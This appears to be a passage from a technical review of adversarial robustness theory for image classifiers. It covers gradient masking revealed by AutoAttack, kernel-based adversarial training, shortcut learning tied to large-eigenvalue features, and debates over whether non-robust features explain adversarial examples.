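*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the four attacks in AutoAttack. One is a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and the small convolutional network kept 66.33% accuracy against it. Another version of PGD, which uses a different loss and pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.00%. So did FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.03%. Since two of the successful attacks follow gradients, the network's outputs must still have informative gradients, which the cross-entropy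 loss hides.

The likely cause is overconfidence, the same rounding problem that may explain delayed robustness. In single-precision arithmetic, once the correct output exceeds every other output by about 17, the part of the gradient that would lower the correct output becomes zero. At margins of around 100, the rest of the gradient becomes zero too. The alternative loss in AutoAttack divides the margin by a difference between outputs, so multiplying all the outputs by ten does not change the loss.

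Measurements on the small convolutional network fit this explanation. As training on adv-KIP images continued, the loss and its input gradient approached zero on correctly classified test images and grew on misclassified ones. The network was extremely confident about nearly every image. With adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups, and the network was less confident than its accuracy justified. Small gradients alone don't prove masking, since a truly robust network can have them too, but the success of the Square Attack shows that the network trained on adv-KIP images is not robust.

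Accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest this is because adv-KIP optimises the formula for the end of training. Another possible reason is overconfidence. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further by enlarging its outputs.

Earlier cases of gradient masking mostly involved defences that added random or non-differentiable parts to the model. Here ordinary networks had ordinary training on modified data. Using the alternative loss for the attack inside adv-KIP did not fix the problem, as three networks trained on the resulting images had between 0% and 2.11% accuracy under AutoAttack.

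The kernel predictors may have the same weakness. Their gradients also shrank while adv-KIP optimised the images, and their published robustness figures come only from FGSM and PGD. The 42.94% and 76.62% on MNIST are therefore upper bounds, and the true robust accuracy could be much lower. Some robustness may be real at smaller budgets. VGG11 trained on adv-KIP images kept 31.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, but a VGG11 trained on the original images would be needed for comparison.

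### Testing the robustified images again

The middle column of the table shows results for a new robustified dataset, which Tsilivis and colleagues made from a network trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks. They also tested the public dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, which comes from a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 63.73% under PGD to 0.47% under AutoAttack, and VGG11's fell from 47.49% to 6.94%. They concluded that the original evidence does not establish that training data alone can make a network robust.

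*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* objects that these networks were trained without data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, which is standard on CIFAR-10 and can change the result considerably. Its own networks, trained on robustified images, had a robust accuracy of 18.93% under AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, one had similar robust accuracies under PGD (14.35%) and AutoAttack (12.37%), so there was little masking. The collapse to nearly zero therefore depends on how the networks are trained as well as on the images. But an encoder trained on robustified images with contrastive learning, which doesn't use labels, had a robust accuracy of only 0.23% at 4/255.

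Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on robustified images. Without RFI, its accuracy was 1.30% under PGD at 8/255. Even this overestimates its robustness, because the same model had 0.03% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the version with RFI. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the corresponding accuracies were 9.63% and 1.05%.

Robustified images can therefore give a network some real robustness to small perturbations if the training suits the images, but hardly any at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues reported 21.85% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is close to the 18.93% under AutoAttack, so their result may be roughly right for their own training setup. But the result does not hold for every network trained on the same images.

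Newer methods optimise data directly for finite networks, but they also fall far short of adversarial training. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compressed CIFAR-10 to ten synthetic images per class. A network trained on these images had 48.31% clean accuracy and 29.12% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation limit.

### Adversarial training at infinite width

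Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, leave the images alone and carry adversarial training over to the kernel predictor. In their model, the attacker follows the gradient of the squared loss for a fixed time instead of stopping at a fixed budget. To first order, this multiplies the error on each training image by a factor of at least one. The larger errors make the network fit those images faster, and the average prediction becomes

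fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θ(X, X) Ξ(t))) Y.

Here Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each image is that image's factor added up over training. In ordinary training with a learning rate of one, every entry would be t. Adversarial training in effect gives each image its own training time. If these times were equal, the result would be an ordinary kernel predictor stopped at that time. When they differ, the exponential mixes the kernel features instead of only rescaling them.

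If training continues forever and all the entries keep growing, the exponential approaches zero. The predictor then converges to f∞, the function that ordinary training produces, and adversarial training loses its benefit. Fu and Wang propose this as the main cause of robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy that often occurs late in adversarial training. Their argument assumes attacks weak enough that no image's training time becomes negligible compared with the longest.

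In the experiments, a finite three-layer fully connected network still had 26.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 20,000 steps of adversarial training, compared with 2.81% for f∞. The theory also assumes a smooth activation function and an input dimension that grows without limit, while the experiments use ReLU units and images of fixed size.

Their algorithm, Adv-NTK, treats the entries of Ξ as adjustable parameters, one for each training image and class. It builds the predictor from 10,000 images and holds back another 2,000. At each of 50 steps, it attacks a batch of the held-back images with PGD and adjusts the entries to lower the loss on the attacked images. The entries need not correspond to an actual run of adversarial training. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

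| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Kernel, fully trained | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |

Adv-NTK clearly improves on the fully trained kernel, even though both use the same kernel function and unaltered images. The comparison with finite networks is less favourable to Adv-NTK than it looks. An accuracy of exactly 10.00% is no better than guessing, so adversarial training had failed in those cases. The other figures come from the end of training, and Fu and Wang acknowledge that Adv-NTK did not beat the best accuracy that finite networks reached during training. On photographs of house numbers, the three-layer convolutional network reached 34.92% with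 adversarial training, compared with 20.20% for Adv-NTK.

Fu and Wang evaluated Adv-NTK only with PGD, which also made the adv-KIP networks look robust, so Adv-NTK still needs to be tested with AutoAttack. They also didn't compare it with a kernel predictor that stops training early. Early stopping alone can improve robustness, and it corresponds to using a single value for every entry of Ξ. If one chose that value on the same attacked images, the comparison would show whether giving each image its own training time improves robustness further.

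## Are large-eigenvalue features the ones a model should rely on?

A feature can withstand every small change to an image and still fail on new images. For example, the dominant colour of a photograph may separate aeroplanes from cars and be hard for an attacker to change, but it misclassifies an aeroplane parked on grey tarmac. Robust accuracy does not reveal this problem when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

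A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, whereas a core feature, such as the shape of the aeroplane, predicts it everywhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. The word "shortcut" has other meanings. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* lists three, and under one of them, any adversarially brittle feature is a shortcut. Under the definition used here, a shortcut can be brittle or robust.

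Lim and colleagues looked for shortcuts among the kernel features that Tsilivis and Kempe had defined, and found them mostly among the features with large eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe had found most of the robust features there too.

### Large clusters have large eigenvalues

The theory covers a linear network, whose tangent kernel is proportional to xᵀx′. The data form Gaussian clusters. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the images and has mean μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. In a biased dataset, the large clusters contain images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the small ones contain the exceptions. Let

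M = Σₖ πₖ μₖμₖᵀ and s = Σₖ πₖσₖ².

Proposition 3.1 states that the kernel's eigenfunctions are proportional to vᵀx, where v is an eigenvector of M. If Mv = av, the eigenvalue of the kernel is

λ = s + a.

This is because xxᵀ averages to sI + M over the data, and the eigenvectors of this average define the eigenfunctions of a linear kernel. A direction that points towards a large cluster has a large value of a, so gradient descent fits it early.

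Proposition 3.2 gives the weights in the trained predictor, f(x) = Σₖ wₖvₖᵀx, when a linear network minimises the squared loss on unlimited data. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, vₖ points along μₖ and

|wₖ| = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

The sign of wₖ is the label of cluster k.

If two clusters have orthogonal means of length 1, contain 90% and 10% of the data, and each have variance 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2. With label +1 for the large cluster and −1 for the small one, the predictor is 0.9x₁ − 0.5x₂. It misclassifies 0.3% of the large cluster and 6.2% of the small one, whereas equal weights would misclassify 1.3% of each. The unequal weights therefore make fewer errors on the training distribution (0.9% compared with 1.3%) but more on a test set with equally large clusters (3.3% compared with 1.3%).

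The imbalance in the weights comes from the variance within the clusters. As the variance goes to zero, both weights tend to 1, whatever the cluster sizes. An earlier analysis by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, assumes that this variance is small. They used the tangent kernel to argue that two-layer ReLU networks favour features that are easy to extract from the input, while linear networks do not. Lim and colleagues drop the small-variance assumption and find that linear networks can favour shortcuts too.

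Lim and colleagues warn that a large eigenvalue does not always mean a large weight. If the mean of the large cluster were twice as long, its eigenvalue would rise to 3.7 but its weight would fall to 0.49. The output at the centre of cluster k would still grow, because the smaller weight multiplies a longer mean. Its size is |wₖ|‖μₖ‖ = 1 − s/λₖ, which increases with the eigenvalue, and in this example it would rise from 0.9 to 0.97.

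*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has a similar result for regression. It bounds how much a model learns from a spurious feature, and this bound grows with the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance matrix.

### Shortcuts in image datasets

Lim and colleagues tested whether these results extend to nonlinear networks on five datasets with known shortcuts.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut in the training data |
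|---|---|---|
| Patched-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | A 3×3 corner patch on 95% of digits 0–4 and 5% of digits 5–9 |
| Colored-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Red colour on 95% of digits 0–4 and 5% of digits 5–9 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | A matching water or land background for 95% of birds |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender, since most blond people in the photographs are women |
| Dogs and Cats | Dog or cat | Dark fur on 95% of cats and 5% of dogs |

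They first drew saliency maps for small convolutional ReLU networks, showing the size of each feature's loss gradient at every pixel. The features with large eigenvalues responded to the patch in Patched-MNIST and the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, they responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair. These are visual impressions from example images. Measuring the share of the gradient that falls on the background, averaged over a test set, would give stronger evidence.

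They also defined two measures for any labelling g of the n training images with +1 and −1. Predictability is yᵀg/n, the correlation with the true labels y. Availability measures how closely g aligns with the leading eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel K:

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖) = Σᵢ (λᵢ/‖K‖)(vᵢᵀg/‖g‖)²,

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For the earlier pair of images with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the labelling (+1, +1) has an availability of 0.999 and (+1, −1) one of 0.053. A network near the fixed-kernel regime fits labellings with high availability first.

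Lim and colleagues seem to report predictability as the share of images on which the two labellings agree. They give 0.950 for the two MNIST datasets, whereas yᵀg/n would be 0.90 at 95% agreement. On this reading, the labellings agree on 98.7% of images in Waterbirds, 99.1% in CelebA and 97.5% in Dogs and Cats.

When trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet relied heavily on the shortcuts. In Waterbirds, it recognised 92.7% of waterbirds on water but only 47.2% of those on land, and it mistook 24.0% of landbirds on water for waterbirds, compared with 0.6% of those on land. In CelebA, it recognised 82.7% of blond women as blond, but only 40.4% of blond men.

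The paper's main comparison is less convincing. It uses a "shortcut label", which is +1 only for waterbirds on water in Waterbirds and only for blond women in CelebA. The network's test predictions matched this label slightly more often than the true one, at about 83% compared with 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% compared with 95.1% on CelebA. But Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label based on what the network predicted for most test images in each group, so it was bound to match the predictions at least as often as the true label did.

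The shortcut labels also had higher availability. After 1,000 training steps with the cross-entropy loss, the average differences over five runs were:

| Dataset | Availability of shortcut label minus true label |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.098 ± 0.013 |
| Patched-MNIST | 0.016 ± 0.006 |

The two photograph datasets provide weak evidence. Each measurement used 500 random training images, and the shortcut and true labels would typically differ on only six or seven of them for Waterbirds and four or five for CelebA. The shortcut label also assigns +1 to fewer images than the true label does, so it is closer to a constant function. A nearly constant function often has the largest eigenvalue, and this alone could raise the shortcut's availability. The MNIST datasets avoid this problem because their shortcut labels split the images about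 evenly. On these datasets, a two-layer network followed the shortcut early in training but later learned much of the digit shape as well. Its final accuracy on Colored-MNIST was about 92%, compared with over 98% when trained on ordinary MNIST. In Patched-MNIST, larger patches had higher availability.

The order of the eigenvalues depends on the starting weights as well as the data. On Dogs and Cats, a ResNet-18 with random starting weights relied on fur colour, and the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label early and late in training. When the same architecture started from ImageNet weights, the true label had higher availability throughout, and the network's predictions followed that label more closely. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the network already had features that distinguish them.

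Availability can also fail to identify a shortcut. In a version of Waterbirds with birds 40% smaller, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights came to rely on the background, although the background label had lower availability than the true label. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, which is correct for 78% of the training images. The true label was closer to this constant answer than the background label was.

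### Is margin maximisation the cause?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain shortcuts differently. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the largest-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training input an output of at least 1 on the correct side. In their example, one coordinate equals the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 coordinates are noise. The shortcut needs only a small weight because it is large, and the model can fit the exceptions with the noise. A model trained on 1,000 examples therefore relied on the shortcut and scored below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was usually wrong.

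If large margins are the cause, penalising them should help. Spectral decoupling, from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), does this by adding a multiple of f(x)² to the loss. Puli and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on the worst-performing group from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA.

Lim and colleagues accept that margins matter but argue that margins cannot be the only cause. In their Corollary 3.3, the penalty on a linear network grows without limit and the outputs shrink towards zero. Near zero, the cross-entropy loss is almost a straight line with the same slope for every image, so the ratios between the feature weights approach those of the squared-loss solution, which already favours the large clusters. If the original loss is the squared loss, the penalty divides all the weights by the same number and does not move the decision boundary. In their ResNet-18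 experiments, shortcuts appeared with the cross-entropy loss, the squared loss and spectral decoupling, and average test accuracy was about the same for all three. Average accuracy can stay about the same even when accuracy on a small group improves, so this result does not contradict the improvements that Puli and colleagues measured.

The two explanations fit different kinds of data. When a core feature gives the label without noise, the squared-loss solution on unlimited data ignores the shortcut, and a strong penalty removes the problem. When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut adds information about the label, so even the best linear predictor for the training distribution uses it.

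### Keeping only the large eigenvalues

A small example shows what can go wrong when a defence discards features with small eigenvalues. Let x₁ represent the background and x₂ the bird. Each is +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. The label is the bird's sign, and the background agrees with it in 95% of training images. By Proposition 3.1, the features are multiples of x₁ + x₂, with eigenvalue 2.0, and x₂ − x₁, with eigenvalue 0.2. The trained predictor is

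f(x) = 0.475(x₁ + x₂) + 0.25(x₂ − x₁) = 0.225x₁ + 0.725x₂.

The table shows how the full predictor and each feature perform. The attack changes each image by at most 0.8 in ℓ2 norm. Conflicting images are those in which the background does not match the bird.

| Predictor | Accuracy, training distribution | Robust accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 99.9% | 89.4% | 98.1% |
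| x₁ + x₂ only | 97.5% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| x₂ − x₁ only | 52.5% | 5.4% | over 99.9% |

Deleting x₂ − x₁ raises robust accuracy by three points but leaves the predictor guessing on conflicting images, because this feature corrects the predictor when the background is misleading. Tested alone, x₂ − x₁ is slightly better than chance and easy to attack, so it looks like a useful, non-robust feature. A defence that ranks features by robust accuracy would delete it first. A defence that ranks them by the share of the labels they account for, as Robust Feature Inference in effect does, would also delete it first, because its share is 2.5% and the other feature's is 90%.

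In this example, a predictor that used only the bird, x₂, would have a robust accuracy of 73.6%, lower than that of any predictor in the table that uses x₁ + x₂. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain why in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. If a model uses both cues, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to divide it between them, so adversarial training can increase reliance on a shortcut. They tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on Waterbirds. All ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background conflicted with the bird. In another experiment, they gave CIFAR-10 images a faint colour tint that helped predict the class. Accuracy under attack rose as long as the test images had the tint too.

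The conflict is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every coordinate at once. Moayeri and colleagues find in a linear model that ℓ∞ adversarial training increases reliance on the shortcut only if the shortcut has a larger scale than the core features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training on ℓ∞ perturbations can even reduce this reliance when the shortcut is moderately correlated with the label or the core feature separates the classes more clearly. Their experiments use only synthetic Gaussian data.

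The claim that a defence based on large eigenvalues would preserve shortcuts in real images is an inference from separate findings, since Lim and colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness and Moayeri and colleagues did not examine kernel features. One could test it by computing the kernel features of Waterbirds, keeping only the most robust ones, and measuring accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

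## How far does the decomposition explain adversarial examples in ordinary networks?

The robust-features account of adversarial examples rests on three premises:

1. Networks trained in the standard way rely on functions of the image that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. These functions exist because of the data, not because of a flaw in one particular network.
3. Reliance on these functions makes the networks vulnerable.

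In the fixed-kernel regime, the decomposition directly supports the first premise. The trained predictor is a sum of known functions, some of which classify held-out images better than chance but fail under FGSM. Ilyas and colleagues had inferred that such functions exist from the behaviour of networks trained on altered images. According to Tsilivis and Kempe, nobody had previously shown them for anything more complex than a linear model. It is less clear how much the predictor relies on them, because the published plots leave out each function's weight in the sum.

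The evidence for the second premise is weaker. A kernel feature depends on both the kernel and the dataset, so finding a brittle one does not show that the images alone are responsible. The original definition has a similar problem. Nakkiran points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs that the data never contain. Every dataset then has non-robust features, and what matters is which of the two functions a learning method produces. The kernel at least makes this explicit, because it determines how each eigenvector extends to new images. Showing that the data alone are responsible would require finding the same brittle functions under kernels that extend the eigenvectors in very different ways. Five of the seven kernels that Tsilivis and Kempe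 compared are too closely related to provide this evidence.

The evidence for the third premise is suggestive. The loss gradient splits exactly into contributions from the features, but nobody has reported what share of an attack's effect comes from the non-robust ones. In the truncation test, robustness eventually fell as less robust features were added to the sum, as expected if the premise is true. But adding such features does not always reduce robustness, since on the circle, the predictor remained as robust as before when the brittle waves were added.

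All of this concerns very wide networks with a fixed kernel.

### When the kernel changes during training

In an ordinary network, the tangent kernel changes during training. Its Gram matrix and eigenvectors change too, so no single set of kernel features adds up to the network's output. One can still decompose the kernel at the end of training, but the resulting features add up to the prediction of kernel regression with that kernel, which may differ from the network's prediction.

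The decomposition would be easier to apply to ordinary networks if the kernel settled early. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a consensus among empirical studies that the kernel changes rapidly at first and then, long before the loss converges, mostly in scale. They suggest that the kernel after a few epochs may describe the final network better than the infinite-width kernel does, though they regard the kernel regime's relevance to practical networks as an open question. An experiment by Tsilivis and Kempe suggests that the later changes matter too. After 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training, they replaced a network with its linearisation, which freezes the kernel, and continued training. Training stagnated but did not collapse, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger when they froze the kernel earlier.

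Tsilivis and Kempe also measured how strongly the empirical kernel concentrates on its largest eigenvalues, by dividing the sum of the 20 largest squared eigenvalues by the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. In a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this share was significantly larger with adversarial training against PGD than with standard training, and it remained large. They conclude that the kernel learns to depend more on the most robust features. However, they assumed from their results for fixed kernels that the features with the 20 largest eigenvalues were robust, and did not test this in these networks. On MNIST, training against FGSM instead of PGD made the share smaller than it was with standard training.

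A small example shows why the assumption needs testing. Take the two-layer linear network f(x) = a·wᵀx, where a is a single number. Its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = a² xᵀx′ + (wᵀx)(wᵀx′).

Suppose that the images vary equally in every direction and that the weights start very small, so a² and ‖w‖² remain almost equal during training. After training, the learned function wᵀx has twice the eigenvalue of any linear function orthogonal to it, but it is no more robust than they are. To reverse its sign, an attacker must move the image a distance of |wᵀx|/‖w‖, whatever the eigenvalue. In the norm argument, the feature's threshold has grown by a factor of √2, but the feature map Φ also moves √2 times as far when the image moves along w. A large eigenvalue in a trained network can therefore mean that the network has learned a function rather than that the function is hard to attack.

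### Kernel features in trained networks

Lin gives the best evidence that the empirical kernel's eigenvectors remain interpretable outside the fixed-kernel regime. In the earlier example of addition modulo 29, the leading 56 eigenvectors matched sines and cosines of the input numbers. The next 56 matched sines and cosines of the sum and of the difference, which the network computes from the inputs. The overlap between these 56 eigenvectors and the 28-dimensional space of sines and cosines of the sum was 26.53 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.80 for random vectors.

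The two blocks have different origins. The input waves already appear in the leading eigenvectors before training, because of the architecture and how the data encode the numbers. The waves in the sum hardly appear in the second block at the start. Their overlap with it grows during training, fastest around the time the network begins to get unseen sums right. A decomposition of the initial kernel would therefore have found the input waves but missed the features the network learned to build from them. If image networks behave the same way, the features Tsilivis and Kempe plotted may omit much of what a trained network uses.

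A small transformer trained on the same task uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. In the run Lin reports, it used two. The top five eigenvectors for the output layer had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in the sum at those frequencies, compared with 0.14 for random vectors.

Nobody knows the true features of the language model Gemma-3-270M, so Lin looked for 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it is a noun or in the past tense. Lin used 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. For each property, Lin selected the best of the leading 25 eigenvectors from each of the model's 18 layers and compared it with the best principal component of the activations, chosen from the same number of candidates. The score is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

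| Property of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors scored higher on 13 of the 14 properties; the exception was the third person. Several of the differences are small, and Lin notes that the results are correlational. Nobody has shown that changing the model along one of these eigenvectors changes its behaviour.

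These experiments also don't measure robustness. Numbers and words have no direct counterpart to a slight change in every pixel, so a robustness test would need an image network. The test would require no new theory, because each eigenvector of the empirical kernel also extends to new images as a function that PGD can attack directly. The result would show whether the link between large eigenvalues and robustness still holds when the kernel changes.

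### Brittle by combination

Some functions meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature for an uninteresting reason. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), part of a discussion in Distill of the work of Ilyas and colleagues, examines this using linear features aᵀx to tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. If a has length one and the data have standard deviation s along it, rescaling gives the feature aᵀx/s. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε lowers this feature's correlation with the label by exactly ε/s.

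Goh plotted usefulness and robustness for the principal directions of the data, which correspond to the kernel features of a linear kernel. Directions with little variance were less robust, but they were also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust. Goh then constructed such features in two ways:

- **Ensemble:** add up many fragile directions that are almost useless individually, as in the earlier toy problem with 10,000 weak coordinates.
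- **Contamination:** mix a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one.

Contamination is the more troubling problem for the definition. Suppose that x₁ equals the label, ±1, and that x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01. The feature x₁ + 100x₂ has the same sign as the label 84% of the time, yet an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.05 can make it wrong on almost every input. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although its non-robustness comes from x₂, which carries no information about the label.

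In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows contamination but argue that their experiments rule it out. In the version where each image gets the label of the next class, the attack would reverse only the useless part of a contaminated feature. The informative part would then point to the wrong label, and a network trained on this data would fail on the original test images. But the networks they trained did much better than guessing.

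Kernel features could help separate the two mechanisms. With a linear kernel, the eigenvalues of x₁ and x₂ differ by a factor of 10,000, so the decomposition puts them in separate features. Contamination remains possible only between functions with nearly equal eigenvalues. To look for the ensemble mechanism, one could add up all the kernel features below some eigenvalue and test the sum with and without an attack. If the sum predicts well while its individual members barely beat guessing, the brittleness comes from many weak features combined, which a plot of single features would not reveal.

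### Adversarial examples that are bugs

Nakkiran showed that attackers can also find adversarial examples with no transferable features. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the network's loss on a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran's version also lowers the average loss of ten other ResNet-18s on the true class, so the perturbation has to fool one network while the other ten stay correct. The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last two rows show the results of repeating the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with each kind of perturbation.

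| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the perturbed images, accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network, accuracy on labels shifted by one class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the second kind of perturbation learned to associate the visible content of the images with the wrong labels. The perturbations contained nothing useful for them to learn.

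Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that the result strengthens their explanation of transfer, because networks could not learn from the perturbations that did not transfer. Both points are fair, but the experiment still means that removing the non-robust features from a network would not necessarily remove its adversarial examples.

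Nakkiran's attack could not work against infinitely wide networks in the fixed-kernel regime, because those with the same architecture, training data and zero starting output all learn the same function. The bugs must therefore come from whatever differs between training runs, such as the random starting weights or the order of the batches. The infinite-width decomposition has no term for these differences, but it does imply that the attack should succeed less often as networks in this regime become wider. This could be tested on two-layer networks like those in the transfer experiment.

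Nakkiran's other example has a different cause, which a fixed kernel can reproduce. The images are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1) apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted nearly every label, perturbations of 0.01 made it misclassify almost all test images. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which Hou and colleagues analysed for kernel predictors.

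One could use the decomposition to measure directly how much of a network's vulnerability is due to overfitting, which the robust-features account does not cover. Features that merely fit label noise should do no better than guessing on held-out images, so one could sort the kernel features by held-out accuracy and calculate how much of an attack's effect comes from those at chance level.

### What can a network learn from perturbations?

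The strongest evidence for useful, non-robust features is that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples. *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that wide two-layer networks can generalise from such data. A linear classifier is enough to show how this can happen.

Suppose that a classifier has learned the weights w, and let u be w divided by its length. For each training image xⱼ, choose a random target tⱼ of +1 or −1, move the image by εtⱼu towards that target, and label it tⱼ. A new linear classifier, trained briefly from zero on this data, has weights proportional to

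Σⱼ tⱼ(xⱼ + εtⱼu) = Σⱼ tⱼxⱼ + nεu.

The visible content of the images has random signs in the sum and mostly cancels, while the perturbations all add up in the direction u. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a typical length of 28 and ε = 0.5, the visible content sums to a vector of length about 2,800 and the perturbations to one of length 5,000. The new weights therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the old ones.

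This calculation holds for any direction w, robust or not, so robust features can leak into the perturbations even when the targets are random. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. That is too much to ignore, though leakage need not account for most of the result.

The next-class version is more demanding. With two equally common classes, the target is always tⱼ = −yⱼ, and the new weights are proportional to

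−Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ + nεu.

If the original classifier also trained only briefly, w points along Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. The new classifier then learns the same direction only if ε is larger than half the distance between the class means. Otherwise it learns the opposite direction and gets most test images wrong. In this simple model, learning succeeds only when the attack can reverse the difference between the classes, so success is evidence of a non-robust feature. For the same reason, the next-class result of Ilyas and colleagues is stronger evidence than the higher accuracy they report for random targets.

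*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another comment in the Distill discussion, suggests that the new network may simply be copying the old one (distillation). Ilyas and colleagues reply that the new network may have a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. They say it can copy only the features that the first network used, which is what they had claimed. The linear calculation partly supports this reply. The new classifier does copy w, but it can predict the labels of clean test images only if w also predicts them. The experiment therefore gives more support to the premise that networks use such features than to the premise that the data alone create them.

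*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions how useful non-robust features are. Those that worked well in supervised classification transferred poorly to contrastive learning, masked image modelling (which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image) and diffusion models. The paper concludes that they are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training than to genuine properties of the images. This challenges the second premise but not the first, since a feature that helps only one kind of training can still leave the resulting network vulnerable. The usefulness of kernel features depends on the labels by definition. One could calculate the empirical kernels of a supervised network and a contrastive one on the same images, find the non-robust features that predict the class in each, and measure the overlap as Lin did. A small overlap would support the paper's conclusion.

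*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. In its experiments, a classifier trained on images in which only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. The polynomial formula of Karkada and colleagues suggests how this could happen. A robust feature might follow a leading principal component z₁, while a more fragile one follows the product z₁z₅₀. These are separate kernel features, but both depend on z₁. If many non-robust features have this form, deleting them also discards information about patterns that an attacker can hardly change. Comparing the gradient images of robust and non-robust features would show how often they share patterns in this way.

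### Superposition

A newer account attributes adversarial examples to how a network stores information. In this literature, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and its reading of one concept includes a little of the others. This interference is usually small because only a few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 concepts each have an inner product of 0.1 with a target concept, changing the target alone by 0.05 shifts its reading by 0.05, while changing all 101 concepts by that amount shifts it by 0.55.

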